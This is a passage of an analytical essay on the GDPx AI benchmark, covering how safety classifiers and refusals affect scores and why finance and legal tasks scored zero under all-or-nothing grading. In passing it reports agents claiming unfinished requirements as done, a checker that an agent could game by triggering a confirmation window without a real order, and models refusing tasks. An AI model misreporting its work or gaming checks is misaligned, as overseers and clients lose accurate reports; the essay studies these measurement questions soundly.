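Fleet wrote the alignment tasks. When SemiAnalysis listed the best models by domain at launch, it named no winner in this one.

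Safety filters can interfere with safety research because people who work on alignment often have to handle the behavior they want to prevent. They write requests that a model should refuse, study transcripts in which a model deceives its user, or train a small model to misbehave to test ways of detecting this. Out of context, some of this material looks like misuse, and a classifier may treat it that way.

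GDPx scores professional work, so its alignment score would indicate how good a model is at alignment tasks, not how well the model behaves. A cautious model could even lose points because of its caution.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra differs from GPT-6 Astra

Blocks and refusals need to be considered together. Kan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than the older GPT-6 Astra, but that the model itself refuses tasks that the older model's classifiers blocked. A customer with one of those tasks gets no result from either model.

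Looking only at the classifiers would give the false impression that OpenAI had become more permissive. A benchmark that excluded blocked attempts but counted refusals as failures would also be misleading. A task that was blocked for GPT-6 Astra and refused by GPT-6.2 Astra would lower only GPT-6.2 Astra's score. The newer model could then appear to have lost ability when only the form of the safeguard had changed.

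Weaker classifiers could in principle have produced part of GPT-6.2 Astra's large gain in overall score by letting more attempts run to the end. That part is probably small, because the new model declines tasks that the old filters blocked. Most of the gain more likely reflects better work.

Refusals are harder to count than blocks. A classifier typically stops an attempt outright, but a model can decline one part of a task and complete the rest, or deliver a deliberately limited version and explain why. Someone then has to decide whether the result is a refusal or poor work.

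### Whether a blocked task should count

Kan and colleagues see a case both for and against counting blocked tasks as failures. The case for it is that classifiers make a model less useful in fields like cybersecurity and biology. But they find it "quite unfair" to penalize a model for a safety refusal if the goal is to measure its intelligence, so they accept either leaderboard as correct.

The first argument is stronger for someone buying a model. A hospital's security team gains nothing from a skill it cannot use, and it would choose the wrong supplier if it relied on a score that ignored blocking. But the main score is only a rough guide to a particular customer's experience, because some developers give approved organizations wider access than the public, and a team with such access might rank the models differently.

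The second argument is stronger for someone who wants to know how far AI has advanced. A new model with a stricter filter can score below its predecessor in biology even if it understands the subject better. Anyone who used the main scores to track progress would then mistake the filter's effect for a decline in ability.

People who assess AI risks need both kinds of result. Riley reports that Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder Full would reach the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats without safeguards, but rated the risk as moderate or lower with them. The first assessment concerns what the model might be capable of, while the second, like GDPx's main score, concerns what a user can get from it. A low biology score therefore doesn't show that a model would be harmless if its safeguards failed.

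SemiAnalysis's second leaderboard omits the three domains. This removes the effect of blocking, but it also removes the tasks in those domains that models completed or got wrong. A model that is poor at biology benefits as much as one that a filter blocked. Publishing the rate of blocks and refusals beside each domain score would keep those results.

### The launch ranking without the three domains

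With the three domains left out, OpenAI and Anthropic held most of the top places at launch. SemiAnalysis judged that Meta, SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were meaningfully behind. It considered only one other model, Gemini 4 Carbon, comparable to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Carbon probably benefited from weaker classifiers in biology, but it stayed close to the leaders on the shorter list, which excludes biology. Its second place in the main ranking was therefore not just a result of light filtering. The shorter list also excludes cybersecurity, so Muse Wonder Full lost its best-known advantage.

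The published overall scores show how such a change can happen. GPT-6 Astra's 9.6 corresponds to about 106 points summed over 11 domains, and Muse Wonder Full's 9.0 to 99. Suppose, for illustration, that Muse Wonder Full had scored 30 more points than GPT-6 Astra in the three excluded domains combined. GPT-6 Astra would then lead by about 37 points over the other eight domains, or 4.6 points on average, compared with 0.6 in the main ranking.

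Excluding the three domains raises a model's overall score only if its average in them is lower than that score. Opus 5.5, which scored 12.0 overall, would rise to 16.5 if it had scored zero in all three.

SemiAnalysis was "pleasantly surprised" that the shorter ranking, which leaves out the filtered domains, matched its own impressions of the models. This is mild support at best, because people form most of their impressions in everyday use, where filters rarely interfere, so a ranking without those domains should match them better anyway. It would still be the wrong ranking for a security team, because filters may block the tasks that team needs done.

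The omission also changes the weight of everything that remains:

| | All 11 domains | Without the three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each domain | 1/11 = 9.1% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Weight of finance and legal together | 2/11 = 18.2% | 2/8 = 25% |
| Highest possible score with zero in both | 81.8 | 75 |

Finance and legal make up a quarter of the shorter ranking, but nearly every model scored zero in both, so the other six domains effectively decided the order at launch. The corresponding November 26 leaderboard also switched to partial grading for finance and legal, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from launch.

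## Why finance and legal tasks scored zero

In its launch post, SemiAnalysis said the finance and legal tasks were so hard that "basically every model scores exactly 0". The statement covers two of the 11 domains, not including quant trading, and the 20 models that SemiAnalysis had tested by then. It also depends on binary grading, the default in both domains.

The result is surprising because even leading models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra seem to have scored zero. Some of the 20 models are small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, and I would expect them to struggle with hard legal work.

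"Basically" leaves room for an exception, though SemiAnalysis named none when it reported the zeros. If the 14 data partners had each written an equal share of the 206 tasks, finance and legal would have about 15 tasks each, or 45 attempts per domain at three attempts per task. One success would give a model a domain score of 2.2 and add 0.2 points to its overall score, so the overall scores can't show whether some model completed a legal task once.

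A model that scored exactly zero fell short somewhere on every attempt. Safety classifiers probably contributed little to this result, since SemiAnalysis names only cybersecurity, biology and alignment as domains where classifiers sometimes stop a model. The zero does not show whether the attempts were nearly right or almost worthless.

### What the tasks involve

SemiAnalysis gives no examples of Living Context's finance tasks or Chakra's legal tasks in its discussion of the launch results. It also does not say what documents the agents received, what they had to deliver or how long a professional would need to do the same work.

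Chakra Labs describes its general approach to designing tasks in *RL Environments are Worthless*, an essay by co-founder Nirmal Krishnan. AI labs use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a job and receives a reward when it succeeds, and many companies sell them realistic copies of popular apps for this purpose. Krishnan argues that the labs are really paying for the training tasks rather than the copies, and that a good task is difficult, realistic, reliably checkable and hard to cheat on.

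Krishnan suggests making tasks hard enough that "pass@5", the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is below 30%. If the attempts are independent, 30% corresponds to a success rate of about 7% per attempt, so a model would score about 7 in a domain made up of tasks at that limit. The GDPx legal tasks were evidently harder than that for nearly every model. Chakra may have deliberately made them harder than its training tasks, because a model learns little from a training task if it never succeeds and so earns no reward, while a benchmark task can be useful even if only a future model will solve it.

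Krishnan also wants checks to be "both sound and deterministic", so that the same model gets the same score next year. In his example, the checker for a food-delivery task looks only for a confirmation window, so an agent could learn to make the window appear without placing a valid order. If Chakra applied the same standard to its GDPx tasks, its checkers would tend to test facts that are definitely right or wrong, such as a filing deadline or a sum owed, rather than how persuasive a memo is.

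Less is known about Living Context's tasks, but SemiAnalysis named finance and cybersecurity as fields where only an expert can write fair tasks that meet its target of a success rate below 20%. A score of zero meets that target, but tasks that hard don't separate good models from bad ones.

Other benchmarks show more clearly what long legal and financial tasks look like. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks from Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for legal work. Each task starts with an instruction of about 50 words on average, like a request from a law firm partner to a junior lawyer. The agent also gets the case files and has to work out which ones matter.

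One of Harvey's tasks concerns the fictional sale of a software company for $458 million. Some of the company's contracts contain change-of-control provisions, which give the other party new rights if the company gets a new owner. For instance, a customer might be able to cancel, or an exclusive license might stop being exclusive. The agent has to find these provisions among eight important contracts and other, less relevant documents, rate the risk each one poses to the deal, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. Harvey's graders check the memo against 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that the task's designers planted in the files.

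*DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) presents 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. For each task, an agent receives a request and a data room, the set of documents a seller shares with possible buyers, containing 19 files on average. Experts wrote an average of 84 criteria per task, covering the finished work, how the agent did it and the judgment it showed.

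GDPx tasks may be shorter or longer than these. But any task that involves reading many documents and producing a reliable memo or valuation gives an agent many chances to make a mistake, and under binary grading one mistake can fail the whole task.

### How small errors add up to a zero

Suppose a task has *k* criteria, and a model meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all of them is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times:

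P(full success) = pᵏ

On a task with 50 criteria, a model that meets each one 95% of the time succeeds in only 7.7% of attempts. At 99%, it succeeds in 60.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of criteria, including Harvey's 57 and the DeepFinance average of 84.

| Number of criteria | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 60.5% |
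| 57 | 0.2% | 5.4% | 56.4% |
| 84 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 43.0% |

A model can do good work and still score exactly zero in a domain. For example, a model that meets 90% of the criteria on tasks with 50 criteria each would have about a 79% chance of completing none of 45 attempts. A model that meets 95% would have less than a 3% chance of completing none, and would typically complete three or four. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for GDPx.

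The formula also means that a binary score can stay at zero for a long time and then climb quickly. On tasks with 84 criteria, a model that improves from passing 90% of individual criteria to 95% raises its rate of full success from almost zero to 1.3%, and 45 attempts could easily include no full success at that rate. A smaller improvement, from 95% to 99%, lifts the rate to 43%. A string of zeros is therefore poor evidence that models have stopped improving at financial work or are years away from completing it.

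### What happens when errors come together

In practice, errors are rarely independent. In Harvey's change-of-control task, each of the nine planted issues has four to nine criteria, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. An agent that overlooks a contract will fail every criterion for the related issue, while one that finds it has a fair chance of meeting them all.

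In the extreme case, a model meets either all of the criteria for an issue or none of them, so the task has nine independent parts instead of 57. A model that gets each part right 95% of the time would then complete 63% of its attempts. With 57 independent criteria and the same average, it would complete 5.4%. When errors cluster, more attempts have no errors at all, so the simple formula, which assumes independence, overstates how hard full success is.

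Uneven difficulty can have the opposite effect. If a model always meets 49 of a task's 50 criteria but never the other one, it meets 98% of the criteria and never completes the task. The missed criterion could be a subtle point that only a specialist would notice, or a mistake by the task's designer. One such criterion in each of a domain's tasks would be enough for every model to score zero in that domain.

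Errors can also repeat from one attempt to the next. A model that misunderstands a tax rule is likely to misunderstand it on all three attempts at a task, so 45 attempts on 15 tasks provide less evidence than 45 attempts on 45 different tasks.

### The same gap in other benchmarks

Several benchmarks report both how much of the work a model got right and how often it got everything right, and the two figures are usually far apart.

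AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, tests agents on office projects that would last several weeks. The agents have to find what they need in thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on just 3% of the 91 tasks. On 60 of the tasks, at least one model passed more than half of the criteria.

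The Decoder reports that weaker models overlooked relevant files or handed in unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. This fits the idea that the best models' zeros on GDPx come partly from near misses. The 3% figure is out of date. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists version 1.1 of the benchmark.

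SWE-CoWork shows the same gap in programming, where agents passed about 63% of tests but finished fewer than 8% of assignments. Faisal reports that in the benchmark's simulated software company, Opus 5.5 took 93% of its first questions to the right colleagues but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held. Of the requirements that the agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests.

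The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. Test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of finished assignments did not change. The researchers concluded that the obstacle is the whole process of gathering requirements, reconciling them, building the change and checking it. All-or-nothing grading is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. If each assignment had 20 independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 63% to 79% would raise the rate of full success from 0.01% to 0.9%, less than one extra assignment out of 101.

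Stripe found a smaller gap when it tested coding agents on connecting software to its payment system. According to Faisal, the average score was 78.1%, and 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

These pairs of figures also give a rough idea of how much errors cluster. Under the formula, a task with about five independent checks would produce Stripe's two numbers, and a task with five or six, or slightly more, would produce SWE-CoWork's. If the GDPx finance and legal tasks behaved like five independent checks, a model that met 90% of the requirements would complete 59% of its attempts, and a model that met only half would still complete about 3%. A domain score of exactly zero would then suggest serious faults throughout the work.

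The zeros could come from work that is 90% right or less than half right, depending on how many separate requirements a task has and whether errors cluster in the same tasks. Near misses are more plausible for long documents with dozens of criteria. But the best model met only 57.6% of the criteria on DeepFinance, which gives partial credit, so poor work is also a plausible explanation.

Agents can score above zero under strict grading. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the AI data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks on professional documents in ten fields, including finance and law. Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf* explains that a model gets credit for a task only if it satisfies every criterion. The best score on Surge AI's leaderboard is still 35%, and GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both score above 30%. Each task gives the agent one or more PDFs and a question to answer, which is probably a smaller job than Chakra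 or Living Context assigned. The zeros on GDPx must therefore come from strict grading combined with tasks that are long, difficult or both.

### The partial-grading leaderboard of November 26

Partial scores for finance and legal would show how close the models came to passing. The second leaderboard, which Kan and colleagues published on November 26, uses partial grading in both domains but leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The difference between a model's scores on the two leaderboards therefore reflects both the change in grading and the change in domains.

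The following two hypothetical models have the same score on both leaderboards, although one is much better at finance and legal work.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and legal, binary grading | 0 in each | 0 in each |
| Cybersecurity, biology and alignment | 10 in each | 0 in each |
| The other six domains | 15 in each | 20 in each |
| **Main leaderboard** | **10.9** | **10.9** |
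| Finance and legal, partial grading | 50 in each | 35 in each |
| **Second leaderboard** | **23.8** | **23.8** |

Both models gain 12.8 points. Almost all of Model A's gain comes from the change in grading, while about a third of Model B's comes from removing three domains where it scored zero.

A different comparison would isolate the effect of grading. The launch leaderboard without those three domains still used binary grading for finance and legal. For a model on both of these shorter leaderboards, the domains are the same and only the grading differs, provided that SemiAnalysis did not rerun the tasks in between. If the model scored zero in finance and legal at launch, then:

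partial finance score + partial legal score = 8 × (November score − launch score)

For example, a rise of five points would mean the two partial scores add up to 40, an average of 20 each. Gemini 4 Carbon would be a good model to check because its main score was 10.9 on both dates, which suggests that SemiAnalysis kept its original results.

This method doesn't work for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because both came out after the launch. Their main scores also don't show whether either model completed a finance or legal task under binary grading. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored zero in finance and legal, it would need to average 23.6 in the other nine domains to reach its 19.3, and Fable 5.2 would need to average 20.0 to reach its own score. Both models could easily have reached those averages, but their scores are equally consistent with a few successes in finance or legal.

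Kan and colleagues still called the two domains "extremely difficult" when they switched to partial grading. This suggests that binary scores in finance and legal were still too low to distinguish most models, even after OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger ones. One of the new leading models may nonetheless have scored above zero.

The change also gives finance and legal much more influence over the ranking, on which they had almost no effect at launch. Model A's partial scores of 50 in these domains add 12.5 points to its total, more than the other six domains combined. If models' partial scores in finance and legal differ widely, they could now determine which model ranks first.

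### The case for binary grading

A single mistake can make an entire piece of financial or legal work wrong. Suppose an agent values a company by multiplying its yearly profit of $10 million by eight and subtracting its debts. The company owes $30 million, so its shares are worth $50 million. If the agent misses a $20 million loan, it values them at $70 million, which is 40% too high. The agent would still earn most of the credit under partial grading, because its method and arithmetic are correct and it read nearly every document properly, but a buyer who relied on its valuation would pay far too much.

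Harvey counts a legal task as complete only if the agent meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues write that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", because one of the two missed risks could change the price of the deal, force the team to redo its analysis before closing, or come to light too late.

Partial grading can also score worse work higher. Many criteria on a long rubric are easy to meet, such as correctly naming the parties to a contract. A model that meets all of these but misses the clause that could stop the deal may score higher than one that finds the clause but leaves out several minor facts. Binary grading at least gives no credit to work with a fatal omission. It also makes it harder to earn a pass by padding a memo with every point that might be on the rubric, although padding can still help if the rubric doesn't penalize irrelevant or false statements.

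Agents are poor judges of their own work, which strengthens the case for strict grading. In SWE-CoWork, nearly a third of the requirements that agents reported as finished were not, and a client can't tell from such a report which parts need checking. The relevant measure for a client who wants to use the work without checking it is the rate of full success, which was zero or close to it on GDPx's finance and legal tasks.

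### The case against it

Law firms and banks seldom use drafts by junior staff until senior staff have corrected them. Grupen and colleagues expect lawyers to move towards "delegate and review", and Harvey's agents have to produce work that is ready for review. A memo that covers eight of ten risks shouldn't go to a client as it is, but it may save many hours if a lawyer will check it anyway.

How much time a draft saves depends on how long it takes to find its mistakes. Consider a DeepFinance task that takes a professional 27 hours. If a reviewer can check and correct the agent's work in ten hours, the draft saves 17. In the example of the missing loan, the correction takes a minute, because changing one number in the spreadsheet updates the valuation. But the reviewer first has to discover that a loan is missing, and may need to reread the whole data room to do so. Hahn and colleagues found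 that leading models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs, an error that checking the arithmetic will not reveal. As models improve, their mistakes are likely to become rarer and subtler, making it harder to decide how much checking is worthwhile.

An example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a benchmark on tax work, can support either side. A client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. To get a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly concludes that both dates meet this requirement, but it doesn't mention that she will stop meeting it around the end of August 2027.

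Leaving out the deadline could cost Anna a lot of money if the sale falls through and she waits for a better offer, so a strict grader has good reason to fail the answer. But the agent answered the question she asked, and a tax adviser who knows the rule could add the deadline in one sentence. With a zero, this answer gets the same grade as one that gets the residence rule wrong.

Binary grading also gives trivial and serious faults the same weight. Harvey's criteria include formatting choices as well as facts, deadlines and amounts of money, and all of them have to pass. A good memo can therefore fail because of formatting that a lawyer would easily fix.

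The grader's mistakes compound across criteria just as the model's do. Suppose a grader correctly passes a criterion that the work meets 99% of the time. A flawless memo would then pass all 57 criteria in only 56% of cases. Under partial grading, the same grader would take about one point off the memo's score. Even with a perfect grader, an expert with a 99% chance of meeting each of 84 criteria would fail more often than not. A binary score of zero for models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often experts succeed under the same rules.

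Some financial work has no single right answer to grade against. micro1, which has tested models on financial tasks, distinguishes treasury work, such as forecasting a company's cash flow, from venture capital and trading. Treasury staff mostly apply a defined method to orderly data. Investors have to form a view and commit money to it, and two good investors may disagree. An all-or-nothing rule therefore suits a cash-flow forecast better than an investment recommendation, which may be sound but fail because the expert who wrote the rubric reached a different conclusion.

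The strongest reason to doubt binary grading on GDPx is that the zeros in finance and legal neither distinguish the leading models nor show their progress. Partial grades do both better, even if they overstate how much of the work a client could use.

Cognition's coding benchmark gives partial credit only to work that meets every essential criterion. Using that rule here would avoid some of the faults of each method. The valuation that missed a $20 million loan would still score zero, while a sound memo with a formatting error would keep most of its credit. The experts who write the tasks would have to decide in advance which omissions warrant a zero, and they would not always agree, as Anna's condo shows.

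## How the same models do on other finance and legal tests

Several other tests show that AI agents can do some finance and legal work, despite their zeros on GDPx. In September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model overall when GDPx launched, scored 73.5%. Other results are much closer to those on GDPx. Opus 5.5 completed only 9% of a set of legal tasks where one missed requirement means failure.

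### Financial work

The evaluation company Vals AI tests agents on research that financial analysts do. According to *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), the paper on the test's original version, seven experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms helped identify common tasks that rely on public financial documents. An AI judge checks each answer against specific parts of an expert's solution.

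Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent* on November 19 with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. Fable 5.2 averaged three and a half minutes per test. The top 30 models scored within nine points of one another. GPT-6.2 Astra, which led GDPx a week later, came 27th with 60.75%.

DeepFinance, dated November 5, sets much longer tasks, which take a professional about 27 hours on average. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 57.6% of the criteria. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 54% and 55%, and the differences among these four models are not statistically significant. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.17 per task, compared with $6.73 for GPT-6 Astra.

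Hahn and colleagues describe two tasks in which agents calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, agents used the wrong earnings figure to work out how much a company could borrow. In a task on drug royalties, they applied the payment rules to a forecast that left out a sales channel. Agents also rarely questioned the assumptions they received. When a chief financial officer and an analyst disagreed, the agents made little effort to reconcile the two views.

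One DeepFinance task shows how much can depend on a single judgment. An investment firm wants to buy a company called Corliss. The seller asks for $50.5 million at completion, plus $3 million later if two new parts both go into production. The agent has to read 18 files, including emails and a chat log, and recommend a price.

Under its pricing rules, the firm counts income from the parts only if the chance of production is at least 80%. Both parts need the same approval, which has a 95% chance of being granted, and each then has a 90% chance of passing its own trial. The chance that both succeed is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 77%, so the income doesn't count. An agent that checked each part separately would get 85.5% for each and wrongly include the income.

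The agent also has to notice that the buyer can choose the completion date. Waiting until April 1 changes how the shareholders divide the money, which lowers the price the buyer needs to offer from $52.06 million to $50.80 million. Hahn and colleagues report that every attempt by the leading models missed a $1.25 million saving in an acquisition task, which is almost certainly this one. Several agents found that the buyer could choose the date but did not use this to lower the price.

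The rubric for the Corliss task has 136 criteria, one of which requires a price between $50.80 million and $50.81 million. Under binary grading, all of those attempts would have scored zero. Hahn and colleagues don't report how often a model met every criterion on the other tasks, but it was probably rare, since the average was 57.6%.

That average also doesn't measure how much of the work a client could use, because the criteria cover the agent's methods and assumptions as well as its results. An agent can earn credit for finding the right document and still recommend the wrong price. But errors cluster here too, so one wrong earnings figure can make an agent fail many criteria at once.

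Surge AI's DAYJOB benchmarks use a pass rule almost as strict as GDPx's. By October 27, they covered healthcare, finance and tax, but not law. In the tax benchmark, an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Sonnet 5.5 led with 10.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Opus 5.5 with 9.2%.

The 50 tax assignments have a median of 30 files each. In one of them, a company that services industrial silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but a log shows its crews working in five states, so it may owe tax in the others. The agent has to find this in the records because the client doesn't know to ask about it.

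In the example of Anna's condo, Surge AI found that OpenAI's Astra missed the 2027 deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus identified it every time.

### Legal work

In Mercor's law-only ranking for APEX-Agents, *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*, GPT-6 Astra is first with 73.4%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 71.9% and Opus 5.5 with 71.2%. These figures are pass rates, the share of tasks a model passes on a single attempt. The overall APEX-Agents figures are probably pass rates too, because Opus 5.5's 73.5% overall is close to its pass rate on law and well below its mean score on law, 85.7%.

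Scores are far lower on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which grades each task all-or-nothing. Two companies run it on a set of 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, dated November 19, Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.08% of the tasks completed, though it met 96.3% of the criteria.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check for hallucinations, defined as statements that conflict with the source documents or have no basis in them. An agent scores zero on a task if its work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Astra for Law 6.2 had the best score in November, at 20.8%. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the original version as GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work.

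Artificial Analysis uses a change-of-control review, like the one in the previous section, as a public example. An agent could find every clause on the rubric and still write that a customer must consent to the sale when the contract requires only notice. The deal team might then delay closing to get consent it doesn't need. A rubric that lists only what the report should contain could miss this error.

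Such errors are common, but their frequency varies greatly between models:

| Model | Vals AI score (%) | Artificial Analysis score (%) | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8 | 10.0 | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3 | 13.1 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3 | 9.4 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3 | 9.4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3 | 15.0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1 | 8.6 | 0.03 |
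| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 0.75 |

The two OpenAI models rarely hallucinate and score about the same on both rankings. The models from Meta, Alibaba and xAI hallucinate far more often and score roughly half as high with Artificial Analysis as with Vals AI. The hallucination check probably causes much of that drop, though Artificial Analysis and Vals AI also use different AI judges and different software to run the agents. Fable 5.2 is an exception. It hallucinates about as often as Grok 4.7 but scores slightly higher with Artificial Analysis than with Vals AI.

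A law firm that compared models only by the share of criteria they met could choose the wrong one. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any of the leading models on Artificial Analysis' list, but made 1.68 material hallucinations per task.

### The results side by side

The table gives the best score on each test, along with the score of Opus 5.5. All dates are in 2026.

| Test | Task length | Grading rule | Best score | Opus 5.5 |
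|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, all fields (September) | Several hours | Pass or fail | Sonnet 5.5, 75.5% | 73.5% |
| APEX-Agents, law only (undated) | Several hours | Pass or fail | GPT-6 Astra, 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Finance Agent v2.1 (November 19) | Human time not given; agents take 1.5 to 55 minutes | Accuracy against parts of an expert's solution | Fable 5.2, 69.5% | 67.9% |
| DeepFinance (November 5) | 27.1 hours on average | Share of criteria met | GPT-6 Astra, 57.6% | 54.8% |
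| Harvey, run by Vals AI (November 19) | Human time not given | Every criterion | Gemini 4 Argon, 27.1% | 9.2% |
| Harvey, run by Artificial Analysis (November) | Human time not given | Every criterion and no material hallucination | Astra for Law 6.2, 20.8% | Not in top 15 |
| DAYJOB: Tax (October 27) | Human time not given; median of 30 files | At least 95% of criteria | Sonnet 5.5, 10.8% | 9.2% |
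| GDPx finance and legal (launch) | Not given | Everything right | 0% for nearly every model | Probably 0% |

Opus 5.5's scores alone cover almost the whole range from zero to about 75%, so the range must come from differences in the tasks, the grading, or the agents' tools and settings, rather than from testing different models.

### How much grading explains

Vals AI scored the same work on the Harvey benchmark in two ways. Gemini 4 Argon gets 96.3% if each criterion earns credit and 27.1% if only perfect work does. The gap comes from the grading, since task length, difficulty and tools were the same for both scores.

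Harvey's original tasks have more than 75,000 criteria in total, according to Clawdbytes (2026), an AI news site. That is about 60 per task. If the private tasks are similar, Argon typically missed only about two criteria per task.

GPT-6 Astra's law scores show how much the cost of strict grading varies between benchmarks:

| | Share of criteria met | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, law only | 88.9% | 73.4% |
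| Harvey, run by Artificial Analysis | 90.6% | 8.6% |

Mercor calls the 88.9% a mean score, which I take to be the average share of criteria met. If so, the model did slightly better on Harvey's criteria but completed less than an eighth as many tasks.

The formula from the previous section, P = pᵏ, gives a rough idea of why. If a pass on APEX-Agents also requires meeting every criterion, GPT-6 Astra's two law scores there fit a task with two or three independent checks. Its Harvey scores fit a task with about 25, and Argon's scores in Vals AI's run fit about 35. Pass rates on APEX-Agents and Harvey's benchmark are therefore not comparable measures of legal ability.

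If each of Harvey's tasks had 35 independent criteria, a model would need to meet 98% of all criteria to complete half the tasks. Argon is less than two points below that.

Binary grading alone could explain a zero in finance. Even if each DeepFinance task amounted to only ten independent checks, the best model on that test would pass all ten in just 0.4% of its attempts. If Living Context's finance tasks for GDPx resemble DeepFinance's, almost no attempt would pass.

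Strict grading alone doesn't seem to explain the zero score on legal tasks. Harvey's rule is as strict as GDPx's, yet several models in the GDPx launch ranking completed between 17% and 27% of Harvey's tasks in Vals AI's run. If the GDPx legal domain has 15 tasks, about an equal share of the total, and they are as hard for Argon as Harvey's, the chance that Argon would fail all 15 is 0.9%, even if its three attempts at each task always ended the same way. Under the same assumptions, the chance is 24% for Opus 5.5, which completes far fewer of Harvey's tasks.

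SemiAnalysis hasn't said how many legal tasks there are. If there were only five, Argon would have a 21% chance of scoring zero. But Gemini 4 Carbon, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full also did fairly well on Harvey's tasks, and SemiAnalysis reported zeros for basically every model. Most likely, Chakra's legal tasks are harder than Harvey's, or something in the tasks or their grading makes them harder to pass.

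### Length and clear instructions

Longer tasks usually get lower scores, but they also tend to involve more documents, leave more decisions to the agent and have more criteria.

Short legal tasks are now fairly easy for the best models. The leading models answer the legal reasoning questions in Vals AI's *LegalBench* in about ten seconds, and the best score was 88.56% on October 1. Argon scored 88.30% on LegalBench but 27.1% on Harvey's tasks. Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates* reports a best mean score of 78.7% on a Mercor test of legal drafting and analysis in a single response.

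Mercor's work on accounting gives a closer comparison. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the company hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from APEX-Accounting, its accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got everything right in all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

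The same model scored 54.5% on the full APEX-Accounting benchmark, so simplifying the work seems to make a large difference. However, the study used only four tasks, which may have been easier than average even before they were simplified. Barton describes them as medium-length and well defined, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from less work and how much from clearer instructions.

The accountants' scores are also a reason not to treat 100% as the normal human level. Opus 5 beat even the best of them on these tasks. None of the other results in this section has a comparable human score, so there's no way to tell whether 27% on Harvey's tasks is worse than a junior lawyer would do under the same rules.

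Longer tasks also seem to separate models that look almost equal on shorter ones:

| Model | Finance Agent v2.1 (%) | DeepFinance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.9 | 54.8 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.5 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.3 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.4 | 27.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.4 | 57.6 |

Inkling 2 Small nearly matches Opus 5.5 on Finance Agent, at $0.18 per test instead of $8.91, but meets little more than half as many criteria on DeepFinance. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest score of the six on Finance Agent and the highest on DeepFinance. This supports Kan and colleagues' argument that only hard problems reveal what the most capable models add. A bank that needs quick answers from company filings could save a lot of money with the cheaper model but shouldn't expect the same quality on a long deal.

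However, hours of human work don't reliably predict scores. APEX-Agents tasks take several hours, yet the best models pass about three-quarters of them. To isolate the effect of length, a benchmark would have to compare short and long tasks of the same kind under the same grading rule. *BankerToolBench* (2026) could support this comparison because bankers recorded how long each of its investment banking tasks took them, with an average of five hours and a maximum of 21.

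### Tools, settings and faults in the tests

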